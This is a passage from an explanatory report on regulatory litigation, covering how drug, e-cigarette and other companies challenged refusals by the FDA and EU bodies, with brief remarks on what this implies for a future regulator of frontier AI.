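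In the same month, the FDA denied Vanda a hearing on another drug, tradipitant, which the company wanted to sell for gastroparesis, a stomach disorder. The agency found that the data could not support that use (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Denies Tradipitant Hearing, Says Not Enough Efficacy, Safety Data*). The FDA evidently still thinks it can refuse some drugs without a hearing.

Vanda had also filed a constitutional lawsuit over tradipitant in August 2024. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2024) argued that the mid-level supervisors who sign the FDA's drug decisions are not properly appointed "officers of the United States". If courts accepted this, companies could challenge a refusal without arguing about the science. The judge doubted that the argument would succeed after a recent Supreme Court decision (Law360's *Judge Says Vanda-FDA Appointments Fight Likely Ripe*), but he never ruled on it. He dismissed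 the suit in July 2026 because Vanda's petition asking the D.C. Circuit to review the refusal of tradipitant had ended his court's jurisdiction (Health Law Weekly's *D.C. Circuit Petition over FDA’s NDA Denial Stripes Lower Court of Jurisdiction* (2026)).

Congress could also undo part of Vanda's victory. The FDA's budget request for 2027 includes a proposal that Vanda says would remove the 180-day deadline and replace formal hearings with a quicker internal appeal (Jha, in *Vanda Challenges FDA Legislative Proposal on NDA Timelines and Appeals*).

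In its August results, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) said the jet-lag hearing was due to last five days before an administrative law judge in December 2026. The judge will issue an initial decision, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioner. An approval might now be worth much less than it would have been in 2019, because Hetlioz has generic competitors. Its sales in the first half of 2026 were $21.5 million, down from $37.1 million a year earlier, although about $7 million of orders arrived just too late to count.

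Vanda's record is also some evidence about whether the FDA punishes companies that sue. By October 2024, the company had brought 31 cases against the FDA and other government bodies in five years, including appeals, according to *Vanda-lay Litigation Industries, Inc* (Karst, 2024). Most of the cases listed there were requests for documents. Vanda has lost some important cases, including one in 2020 over limits on its tradipitant trials and another over the FDA's refusal to put the drug on a faster review track.

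Yet in April 2024, weeks after it refused the jet-lag application, the FDA approved Fanapt for bipolar disorder. After the truce, it approved another psychiatric drug, as well as tradipitant for motion sickness. The lawsuits may still have slowed Vanda down by taking up the agency's staff time. When the company complained in 2025 that a hearing on tradipitant was late, the agency blamed layoffs and the workload from Vanda's other lawsuits (Fierce Biotech's *Vanda sues FDA over hearing delay as agency points to mass layoffs*).

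### Conflicts of interest in Europe

In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new drugs and the European Commission makes the formal decision. Judges overturn scientific assessments only for a manifest error, so two companies instead challenged the experts who had advised the EMA.

PharmaMar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In its main trial, patients who took Aplidin went about a month longer before their disease got worse. The EMA thought this was too small a benefit for a drug with severe side effects, and the Commission refused to approve Aplidin in July 2018. PharmaMar complained that two members of the expert group worked for a university hospital with an interest in rival treatments. The EU's General Court agreed in October 2020 and annulled the refusal.

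Germany and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice held that the lower court had wrongly treated the whole hospital as a drug company, and sent the case back.

D & A Pharma, a French company, had more success. The Commission had refused its drug Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, in July 2020. One of the experts the EMA consulted had ties to a competing product, and the agency's conflict-of-interest policy had allowed the expert to take part. The General Court accepted this, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. A legitimate doubt about the expert's impartiality was enough, so D & A Pharma did not have to prove bias.

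That ruling also helped PharmaMar. A few months later, the Commission revoked its six-year-old refusal of Aplidin and returned the application to the EMA. The courts had not faulted the scientific case against either drug, and neither company won an approval in court.

The EMA could have avoided the problem by choosing different experts. A regulator of frontier AI might find that difficult, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the developers or own shares in them.

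### Amarin

Amarin, the maker of Vascepa, sued for the right to talk about a use that the FDA had refused to approve. Vascepa is a purified fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high triglyceride levels. Amarin then ran a trial in people with moderately high levels who were already taking statins, using a design the FDA had agreed to in writing. The drug lowered their triglycerides, as Amarin had hoped.

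By then, trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks. The FDA cancelled the agreement in October 2013. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost, and in April 2015 it received a complete response letter.

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, but the FDA had long treated companies' promotion of such uses as illegal. In May 2015 Amarin and four doctors sued the agency in New York, arguing that this policy violated the right to free speech. Judge Paul Engelmayer granted a preliminary injunction that August, holding that the FDA could not prosecute Amarin for truthful, non-misleading statements about the unapproved use of its drug. The agency settled in March 2016 and agreed to abide by that conclusion.

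Within a year, the lawsuit got Amarin part of what it had wanted from an approval. The company could tell doctors about its trial without having to show that Vascepa prevented heart attacks. But this worked only because Vascepa was already on the market for another use. If a company's only product is unapproved, winning the right to talk about it doesn't let the company sell it. AI developers may be in a different position, because they can argue that a model's output is itself speech.

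Amarin was already running a much larger trial of about 8,000 patients. In 2018 it reported that Vascepa had reduced heart attacks, strokes and other serious cardiovascular events by a quarter. Some scientists argued that the mineral oil in the placebo had harmed the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit. The FDA considered that objection and approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in December 2019.

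## What happened when the FDA refused e-cigarettes in bulk and the makers sued?

The FDA regulates tobacco as well as medicines, and in 2021 it refused more than a million e-cigarette products. Many of the makers were small firms that a refusal would put out of business, so they had little to lose by suing. They could go to a court of appeals within 30 days, without first asking the agency for a hearing. Because their products were already on sale, a court could help them immediately by suspending the refusal.

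### A test that weighs smokers against teenagers

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bans the sale of any tobacco product that came onto the American market after 15 February 2007 unless the FDA authorizes it. The company has to show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The FDA must consider the whole population, including how many smokers the product will help to quit and how many non-smokers will take it up. An e-cigarette that is much less harmful than a cigarette can still fail this test if it attracts enough teenagers.

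The FDA first applied the Act to e-cigarettes in 2016, which made nearly every e-cigarette on sale illegal, so the agency held off enforcement to give the makers time to apply for authorization. When it tried to extend the deadline to 2022, the American Academy of Pediatrics brought the first important lawsuit. A federal judge in Maryland eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020, which made the FDA decide sooner than it wanted to.

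### Refusal by checklist

More than 500 companies applied to the FDA to sell over 6.5 million products, according to the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The average was roughly 13,000 products per company because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application.

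In July 2021 an internal FDA memo proposed a quick way to sort applications for flavoured products. Reviewers would look for a randomized trial or a cohort study that followed the same users over time. An application with neither had a "fatal flaw" and would probably fail. Under a second memo, in August, reviewers would also consider other robust evidence, but the FDA withdrew that memo eight days later. The review form had boxes for a trial, a cohort study, and other evidence of benefit to adults.

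The evidence, whatever its form, had to show that the flavoured product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one did. The FDA reasoned that sweet flavours appeal to teenagers, so a sweet product must offer smokers an extra benefit to make up for that risk. To save time, the agency did not evaluate the marketing plans in which companies described how they would keep their products away from minors.

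The first refusals, on 26 August 2021, covered 55,000 products from three companies. The FDA later estimated that its first wave of refusals covered 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products. The number of applicants is a better guide to how many decisions the FDA made, since it could refuse thousands of products over one missing study.

### The courts divide

The refused companies included Triton Distribution (legally Wages and White Lion Investments) and Vapetasia. Both made bottled liquids for refillable e-cigarettes, in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They had shared the cost of a literature review with other small firms, and Vapetasia had added a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking.

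Both companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. In 2018 it had told makers it would require no "specific studies". In its 2019 guidance it said it did not expect long-term studies, and it gave companies some freedom to choose which products to compare theirs with. In 2020 it said it was mainly worried about cartridges, which neither company made. The agency had also called marketing plans "critical", but it later decided not to read them.

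By January 2024, five courts of appeals had sided with the FDA and one, the Eleventh Circuit, had ruled against it, according to the National Law Review. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2022 that the FDA could not ignore marketing plans that the agency had called critical.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended the FDA's refusal of Triton's applications in 2021, then ruled for the FDA in 2022. It reheard the case with all its judges and ruled for the companies in January 2024. It accused the FDA of "regulatory switcheroos" and objected to the agency's argument that the court should overlook the FDA's errors because it would only refuse the same applications again. That July the Fifth Circuit (2024) relied on this ruling to cancel the refusals of five more small makers.

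### What the Supreme Court decided

On 2 April 2025 all nine justices sided with the FDA on most of the dispute. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" that was unable or unwilling to say exactly what applicants had to provide. But the justices found that, because the FDA had promised so little, it had not broken any promise about scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours, or types of device.

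Alito found that the FDA had warned companies in its guidance that literature reviews were a weaker form of support. Triton and Vapetasia had concluded in their own review that there was not enough evidence to tell whether flavours help people to quit. The FDA had also reasonably objected that Vapetasia's survey did not cover the company's own flavoured products. Both companies had filled their applications with claims about how sweet flavours performed against tobacco ones, which suggested that they knew the FDA wanted such comparisons.

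The "fatal flaw" memo was harder to explain away. The FDA said it had not relied on the memo, and the Court accepted this because judges presume that officials act properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. That presumption helps a regulator that handles applications in bulk, since it will probably have internal memos about how to process them faster.

The FDA argued to the Supreme Court that its failure to consider the marketing plans was a harmless error, because it had read almost identical plans from other companies and still refused their applications. The Court held that the Fifth Circuit had taken too narrow a view of when an error is harmless, and sent the question back to that court. The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have published an answer. Other makers with cases there dropped their claims about sweet flavours and turned to an argument the Supreme Court had left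 open.

### Choosing the court

Because the courts were split, a maker's chances depended partly on where it sued. The Tobacco Control Act allows a challenge either in Washington, D.C., or in the circuit where the challenger lives or has its main office. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is a North Carolina company, so its local court was the Fourth Circuit, which had rejected similar challenges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute*.

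When the FDA refused some of Reynolds's Vuse e-cigarettes, the company sued in the Fifth Circuit along with retailers based there. It joined with them because it could not have filed there alone, according to its law firm, Jones Day (2025). The government objected that Congress never meant retailers to bring these cases and that the FDA does not tell them about a refusal, the ABA Journal reports. The government also said that 75% of e-cigarette appeals were going to the Fifth Circuit, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Supreme Court Backs RJR, Broader Legal Challenges to FDA*.

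Reynolds won 7–2 in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* on 20 June 2025. The Act lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal challenge it, and the Court held that this includes a shop that can no longer sell the product (Perry, Wesneski and colleagues, 2025, *Supreme Court Allows Tobacco Retailers to Petition for Review*). The justices did not decide whether a maker based elsewhere may rely on the shop's location to sue in that circuit. The Fifth Circuit decided in August 2026 that it may.

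A company can now reach the Fifth Circuit by finding a single shop in Texas that sells its product and is willing to join the suit. Law360's *High Court E-Cig Ruling Opens Door For FDA Challenges* (2025) expected more cases there because challengers have generally done better in that court. The FDA therefore has to write each refusal for the court most likely to overturn it, even if most courts would uphold it. Congress could close this route by changing a few words of the tobacco statute. The drug statute, for example, gives the right of appeal to "the applicant", so Vanda could not have reached a different court by having a pharmacy join its suit.

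### An unwritten rule

Before a US agency adopts a binding general rule, it must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments. The FDA had never done this for its requirement that flavoured products outperform tobacco-flavoured ones. It had developed the requirement internally and applied it in individual refusals.

The FDA won the first decision on this argument, the Fifth Circuit's *VDX Distro v. FDA* (June 2026), which concerned a menthol e-cigarette. The maker relied on a part of the Tobacco Control Act that requires public comment on "tobacco product standards", such as a ban on an ingredient. The court held that the FDA's requirement was not such a standard because it was "a balancing test, not a ban", as the FDA Law Blog reports.

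Eight weeks later, a panel of the same court ruled against the agency in seven combined cases. The Fifth Circuit's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) held that the APA required public comment even if the Tobacco Control Act did not. The FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and authorized only a handful, and the judges found it implausible that so many applications had "materially indistinguishable facts". They concluded that reviewers were merely checking applications against a general rule. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had considered much the same review process and found no proof of a rigid rule, though it was answering a different legal question.

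Treating thousands of similar applications alike is fair and saves a regulator time, but the Fifth Circuit took the FDA's uniformity as evidence of an unlawful rule. A regulator can avoid this problem by consulting the public before it starts refusing applications. The FDA proposed a general rule on applications in 2019 but did not finish it until October 2021, after the first wave of refusals.

The ruling did not authorize any products, as Keller and Heckman, the law firm that won the case, acknowledges in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*. The FDA may adopt the same requirement after public comment and refuse the same applications again.

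### Juul

Juul, once the dominant American e-cigarette company, did better, though it never got a ruling on whether the FDA's refusal was lawful. On 23 June 2022 the FDA refused every product Juul was selling in the United States. The agency said Juul's data on genetic damage and on harmful chemicals leaching from its pods were insufficient and conflicting.

Juul asked the FDA to suspend the order while it appealed, and the agency declined, according to Fortune (2022). On 24 June the court of appeals in Washington, D.C., temporarily suspended the order to give the judges time to consider the request, without deciding who was right. The order was one of the FDA's most prominent refusals, and the agency suspended it itself on 5 July, twelve days after issuing it, citing "scientific issues unique to the JUUL application".

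The FDA spent almost two years reviewing Juul's application again. On 6 June 2024 it withdrew the refusal, which made the application pending once more. The FDA (2024) said it did so partly because of new court decisions in other e-cigarette makers' cases. It did not name those decisions, but the Fifth Circuit had ruled for Triton, a small company, five months earlier. If that ruling was one of them, Juul benefited from a decision that the Supreme Court later overturned.

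The FDA authorized Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol pods on 17 July 2025. It relied on evidence that adults were switching completely from cigarettes to these products, according to Kentucky Health News' *FDA authorizes the sale of Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes*. Juul had come close to filing for bankruptcy after the refusal three years earlier, according to Reuters' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025).

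### Why Juul did better than the small firms

A lower court suspended and then cancelled the FDA's refusal of Triton's products, but Triton lost most of its case in the Supreme Court. The makers in the seven combined cases won another review. None of these companies won an authorization through the courts. Juul's authorization came from the FDA.

Better evidence probably explains most of the difference. Juul was asking to sell only tobacco and menthol flavours. Most of the e-cigarettes the FDA has authorized are tobacco-flavoured, and in June 2024 it authorized four menthol products from another maker, NJOY, after seeing evidence that they helped smokers more than NJOY's tobacco-flavoured ones. The small firms mostly wanted to sell sweet flavours and had no comparable evidence. The FDA had also refused Juul over gaps in its toxicology data, which a company can fill without changing its product.

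Money helps an applicant because it pays for evidence. Triton and Vapetasia had to pool resources for a literature review, so they presumably couldn't afford a large trial. But the FDA also refused products from Reynolds, which belongs to one of the world's largest tobacco groups. In May 2026 the agency authorized menthol, mango and blueberry e-cigarettes from Glas, a much less well-known company.

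Juul's size also helped it, as the legal test almost guarantees, because a company can more easily study how many smokers switch to its product if many already use it. Juul claims that more than 2 million American adults have switched completely. Its popularity with teenagers had once been the main argument against it, but the company says under-age use fell by 98% between 2019 and 2025 (Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*).

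Politics is a weaker explanation, at least for the early events, because the FDA suspended and withdrew the refusal under President Biden. The authorization came later, in the first year of President Trump's second term.

The FDA may have retreated so quickly in July 2022 because it found a real mistake, or because it expected to lose to a company that could afford excellent lawyers. The legal scholar Jonathan Adler favours something like the first explanation. He told the Washington Post that the agency had been "overwhelmed and sloppy", according to Environmental Health News' *FDA lifts Juul ban amid vaping industry legal battles*. No judge examined the refusal, so the comparison cannot show whether Juul would have won, or whether the FDA would have corrected itself without a lawsuit. Juul also differed from the small firms in its wealth, its evidence, its flavours and the reason it was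 refused, and one company is not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

### Refused but still on sale

The FDA kept refusing flavoured products while it was losing in the Fifth Circuit. In May 2024, four months after the ruling for Triton, it refused NicQuid, one of the seven makers that won in August 2026. By then it had changed how it wrote its refusals, and it discussed NicQuid's plan for keeping products away from minors and explained why similar measures had failed before. The lawsuits seem to have made the FDA explain its refusals more fully.

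Many refused products stayed on the market. Juul's did throughout, and the Fifth Circuit suspended several refusals while it considered them, including one for a Reynolds menthol product (Reason's *The 5th Circuit Rebukes the FDA for Flouting the Law*). The five makers that won in July 2024 could keep selling until the FDA reviewed their applications again, according to Vaping360's *Fifth Circuit Cites Triton as Precedent to Vacate Five More MDOs*. A long lawsuit is worthwhile for a company that can keep selling during it, even if the company eventually loses.

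Other companies sold e-cigarettes without authorization and without going to court. When the FDA cracked down on sweet-flavoured cartridges, teenagers switched to disposable products such as Elf Bars. Teenage vaping has still fallen since its peak in 2019, and the FDA notes that the decline coincided with tougher enforcement.

By May 2026 the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products. That month it adopted a policy that allows companies to sell some other products before it has authorized them. Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July to overturn the policy (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

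The big tobacco companies object instead to the FDA's delays. In a complaint filed in September, Altria (2026) argues that the FDA still has a backlog of millions of applications and routinely misses its 180-day deadline. Reynolds wants to join that suit, and the companies say that the delays hold up their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). The maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquids, has sided with the FDA in the paediatricians' case, telling the court that its products could disappear from the shelves without the new policy (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

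## What does a company gain by suing if courts rarely order approval?

A company that sues over a refusal can gain time, documents, a second decision, a settlement or a useful precedent, but rarely money. Time matters most to a company already selling its product, because a court can suspend a ban while it hears the case.

### Suspending a ban

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009), Chief Justice John Roberts explained that courts can stay a decision because an appeal takes time, and the ruling may otherwise come too late to help the person who appealed. Jean Marc Nken wanted to avoid deportation to Cameroon during his appeal, but American courts use the same test when deciding whether to stay orders about products.

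In deciding whether to grant a stay, a court considers four factors, which Blackman (2013) quotes in full: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. According to the Immigration Policy Center's *Nken v. Holder*, the first two matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opponent. The Supreme Court rarely explains its emergency orders, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out, so it is hard to tell how it weighs the factors.

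Courts disagree about whether lost sales are irreparable. Traditionally, only losses that threaten to ruin a company qualify, because other losses can be repaid. But a company generally can't recover its losses from the US government, and in 2021 the Fifth Circuit treated the e-cigarette maker Triton's losses as irreparable for that reason. On this view, the government's immunity from damages makes it easier for a company to get a stay.

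In the EU, suing does not by itself suspend a decision, though the court may order a suspension (Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). EU law presumes that the institutions' acts are lawful, so judges suspend them only in exceptional circumstances, as CMS's *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery* explains. The company must show that its case looks sound at first sight and that suspension is urgent because it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final ruling. The judge may then weigh that damage against the harm a suspension would do.

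A dispute over slimming drugs shows how much depends on that last step. In March 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw a group of appetite suppressants, including those containing amfepramone. Its expert committee thought that modest, short-lived weight loss no longer justified the risks. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH* (2002), companies applied for a suspension nine times, and the president of the lower EU court granted every application. One of the applicants was Artegodan, a German company with no other authorized product. The president reasoned that doctors would switch their patients to other drugs and might never switch back. He also noted that the Commission had considered the same data in 1996 and had asked only for new warnings and limits on use.

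The Commission appealed in the other eight cases and won them all in April 2001. One of the losers, the Belgian company Trenker, had submitted an auditor's report predicting that it would not survive. The report assumed that sales had stopped in July 1999, but the drugs were still on the market more than a year later. In *Commission of the European Communities v Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Trenker SA* (2001), the president of the European Court of Justice added that drug companies know regulators may have to act quickly and should protect themselves against the losses. He held that public health outweighed the damage to Trenker even if that damage was irreparable.

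The suspension order protected Artegodan's sales for more than 19 months, until the courts cancelled it in February 2002. It lasted that long because the Commission had not appealed in time. The Commission complained that the order had left Artegodan with a monopoly on amfepramone in Europe.

ADVANZ PHARMA got much less time for Ocaliva, its treatment for a rare liver disease. The Commission revoked the drug's conditional authorization on 30 August 2024. A judge suspended the revocation on 4 September, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA recommends revoking conditional marketing authorisation for Ocaliva* (2024), but the court declined to extend the suspension that November. The company complained in *The conditional marketing authorisation for OCALIVA® across the EU and EEA* (2024) that the court had considered only the damage to the company, not the effect on patients or whether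 the revocation was valid.

### Why pausing a refusal does little

A first refusal is different because suspending it does not give the company permission. In *Moccia Irme SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), a steelmaker asked the European Court of First Instance to suspend the Commission's refusal to let it receive state aid. The court held that the company had no legal interest in a suspension, because the law banned such aid unless the Commission authorized it, and the ban would still apply while the refusal was suspended. The same is true of a new medicine or an unbuilt reactor.

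To help such a company while its case is pending, a court would have to order the regulator to grant temporary permission. Judges very rarely do this, because they would be deciding that a product was safe enough to use before hearing the case.

A refusal to renew an existing permission is closer to a ban. Under the APA, a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old one until the agency makes its final decision. Regulators may also tolerate a product before refusing it, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes, which is why a stay was so valuable to Juul. Companies have much less to gain from an interim order when the regulator requires approval before a product's first use.

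### The regulator's file

An American agency defending a refusal must give the court the record on which it based the decision. The company may learn from it which of its studies the reviewers distrusted and whether they disagreed among themselves. The e-cigarette makers, for example, built part of their case on the FDA's internal "fatal flaw" memo. But without strong evidence of bad faith, judges rarely let a company look beyond the record or question officials.

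The slimming-drug companies benefited from the lower EU court's close reading of the file. The Commission's experts had said that medical guidelines now required such drugs to work in the long term. The court compared the guidelines with successive drafts of the experts' reports and found no proof of this change. This was one of its two grounds for annulling the withdrawals in November 2002, although the Court of Justice later took a different view of the evidence.

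A company that only wants documents can request them under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency withholds them. Most of Vanda's cases were suits of this kind. They cost less than challenging a refusal of approval, and the company does not have to show that the refusal of approval was unlawful.

### How often companies win

Nobody seems to have produced a reliable count of lawsuits over safety refusals. The D.C. Circuit's two recent rulings on refused drugs, one for each side, are too few to estimate how often companies win. The 2002 figures on pilots' appeals to the full NTSB don't help much either, because those pilots were mostly trying to keep certificates they already had.

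*Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a larger study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covers agencies of all kinds. It examines 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* deference than when they did not. These cases concerned what a law meant, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a regulator's doubts about a cooling system or a clinical trial.

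Win rates are also hard to interpret because companies choose which cases to bring. If courts become more deferential, companies may drop their weaker cases, and agencies' win rate may barely change even though courts are less likely to overturn any given refusal. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, uses a theoretical model to work out what win rates can show despite such problems. He finds no consistent association between the deference rules in force and agencies' success in court. So a regulator should not assume that the end of *Chevron* will make it lose many more cases.

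### What happens after a remand

*To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) examined a large sample of appeals court rulings on agency decisions from selected years between the 1960s and the 1980s. Courts upheld agencies in about 71% of cases shortly before *Chevron* and about 81% a year later. The study also followed up cases that courts had sent back to the agencies. In about 40% of these, the challenger eventually obtained a major change in the agency's position.

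A 40% chance of winning a major change after remand is better than the usual picture, in which the agency simply writes a longer refusal. But the challenger has to win in court first. If courts uphold the agency in three out of four cases and remand the rest, a new challenger has about a one-in-ten chance of a major change. The figures are old and cover many kinds of dispute, and a major change may still fall short of approval.

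A later study by the legal scholar William Jordan (2000) is less encouraging for challengers. Jordan found that agencies still carried out their policies in about 80% of cases where the D.C. Circuit had sent back a regulation as arbitrary between 1985 and 1995. The two results are compatible, because an agency can change a decision substantially and still get most of what it wanted. But Jordan studied general rules, and a company that has been refused a licence needs the agency to approve it.

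Sometimes the agency does nothing for a long time. Unless the court sets a deadline or keeps control of the case, the agency can work on it around its other priorities, and a new government or a smaller budget may delay it further.

The NRC refused Honeywell again four months after losing in court. Commonwealth Edison and Juul won approval after a refusal was overturned or withdrawn, but neither won it because of a court's final judgment. By then, Edison had finished its reinspections, and the FDA had spent two more years on Juul's evidence. A second decision seems most valuable to a company that can use the time before it to fill the gap that led to the first refusal.

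### Settlements and precedents

An agency may settle because it expects to lose or wants to free up its staff. It cannot lawfully promise to approve a product that fails the statutory test, so it usually offers something procedural, such as a date for a new review, which is what Vanda obtained. This can be valuable to a company whose application has been stuck for years.

A precedent may last longer than a settlement, but it also benefits companies that didn't pay for the lawsuit. Vanda's ruling on hearings helps every company whose drug the FDA refuses to approve, including Vanda's competitors. A small company with one product has little reason to pay for a rule it may never need again.

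The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that frequent litigants have an advantage over those who go to court once, because they can settle cases they might lose and fight those likely to produce a rule that favors them. A large drug company can do this, but so can the FDA. Walker (2023) treats remand as a remedy for an agency's whole system of decisions, as well as for the individual case. A company with many pending applications may gain more from better decisions on its other applications than from the one it sued over.

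### Money

In the United States, a company whose product was wrongly refused can seldom recover its losses. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.

Two Supreme Court cases show when the government can be liable for approving an unsafe product. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), an airline and the families of passengers sued over a fire aboard a Boeing 707, alleging that the government had been negligent in certifying the plane. The Court rejected the claims because regulators had discretion over how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without required test data. The Court let that claim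 proceed because officials have no discretion to skip a compulsory step.

Both lawsuits were about approvals. If an official is unsure whether a company has supplied all the required data, approving the product carries more risk of damages than refusing it. Officials also risk little of their own money, because since 1988 the government has generally replaced them as defendant in negligence claims over their work.

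English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful decision. RWE had a better basis for a damages claim in Germany over the Biblis shutdown, but appears to have dropped it.

EU law is more open to such claims, at least in principle. The company must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give it rights, and a loss that the breach directly caused. The European Court of Justice generally considers a breach serious enough when the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". If the institution had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough.

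Artegodan tried to use this law after it won its case. The Court of Justice confirmed in July 2003 that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of Artegodan's slimming drug, and the company resumed sales that November. It asked the Commission for about €1.65 million, and the Commission refused.

The lower court dismissed Artegodan's claim. It accepted that the Commission had broken the rules on when a drug may be withdrawn, but excused the breach because the law was imprecise, the science was complicated, there was no precedent and public health came first. A company that gets a withdrawal annulled is not automatically entitled to compensation (Salvatore, 2017, *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*).

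In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the European Court of Justice rejected the claim for a different reason. The Commission was not liable for exceeding its powers unless it had also broken a rule that protects companies. The rules on withdrawing drugs protected Artegodan, but the judges now found that the Commission had not broken them. Doctors had come to agree that a treatment for obesity must work in the long term, and this justified the withdrawal even without new data on the drug. Artegodan had to pay the Commission's costs.

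In 2001, the same court lifted the suspensions that other slimming-drug companies had won. It reasoned that financial loss is not normally irreparable because a company may be compensated later. Artegodan won the annulment but received no compensation for its lost sales.

Schneider Electric, a French company, won some compensation by suing the European Commission. It had already bought 98.7% of its rival Legrand when the Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001 and later ordered it to sell. A court annulled both decisions a year after the prohibition, partly because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to defend itself. Schneider still completed a sale of Legrand it had arranged in the meantime, and claimed about €1.7 billion in damages.

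In 2007 the lower court held that the Commission's procedural failure was serious enough to make it liable, and awarded Schneider two thirds of what it had lost by selling Legrand at a reduced price. The Court of Justice removed that part of the award because Schneider could have cancelled the sale after the annulment and had therefore caused the loss by its own choice, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Sets Aside the Judgment of the Court of First Instance* (2009). Cancelling would have meant paying the buyers €180 million, but the judges said this risk came from a contract Schneider had signed. The company could recover only its expenses from the Commission's renewed investigation, which the European Court of Justice's *European Commission v Schneider Electric SA* (2010) set at €50,000, about 0.003% of the original claim.

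The travel company MyTravel also lost a claim over a prohibited merger, under the test that Mondaq's *The Commission's Liability for Bad Merger Decisions* describes. EU judges have kept the threshold for liability high partly because they worry that easier claims would inhibit the Commission. European regulators have a good legal reason to let companies respond to the case against them, but little legal reason to approve a product they honestly doubt.

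### Time and cost

A company usually waits one to four years after the regulator's final decision for a court ruling, judging by the disputes below. That excludes the years some companies had already spent in the agency's own process.

| Dispute | Time to the court ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell's exemption | About 1 year | The NRC refused again |
| Vanda's jet-lag pill | About 1½ years | The FDA granted a hearing, due in December 2026 |
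| Foreign airlines' DC-10s | Over 2 years | The FAA had already lifted the ban |
| Triton's e-cigarette liquids | Over 2 years | The Supreme Court reversed most of the ruling |
| Artegodan's slimming drug | 2 years 8 months | Sales resumed a year later |
| Heli-Flight's helicopter | Almost 3 years | The company had lost, and lost again on appeal |
| D & A Pharma's Hopveus | 3 years 8 months | The company still had no approval |

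Courts can move faster if they choose. In 2003 the European Court of Justice took an average of 28 months to decide an appeal, but it decided the Commission's appeal against Artegodan in under six months.

Companies seldom publish their legal bills, but disputes over who pays them give some idea of the amounts. Tetra Laval asked the European Commission to repay €924,703.90 for two appeals over its merger with Sidel, while the Commission suggested €67,000, according to the European Court of Justice. Artegodan recovered €22,383.49 for two proceedings, according to the same court's *Artegodan GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007). A company may recover much less than it spent. In the United States, a law that sometimes makes the government pay the winner's fees excludes most businesses worth more than $7 million.

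A hard-fought case with expert witnesses and an appeal might cost a few million dollars. If it costs $2 million and gives the company a one-in-ten chance of an approval it would not otherwise get, the company should sue if the approval is worth more than $20 million. Approval of many drugs, and of almost any airliner or reactor, is worth far more than that, so legal fees cannot explain why Boeing and the large drug companies so rarely sue.

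## Does the threat of a lawsuit make regulators less willing to refuse?

A lawsuit can burden a regulator even when the company gains little from it. The officials who refused Tarn's licence would have to assemble the record, brief lawyers and perhaps spend weeks at a hearing, and a defeat would embarrass them. If they expect this when they decide, they may approve a reactor they would otherwise have refused.

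The evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes regulators less willing to refuse is patchy. Some agencies have backed down after losing one big case, and governments that might owe a foreign company compensation have sometimes held back. But most of the research is about general rules rather than refusals, and its results conflict.

### A simple model

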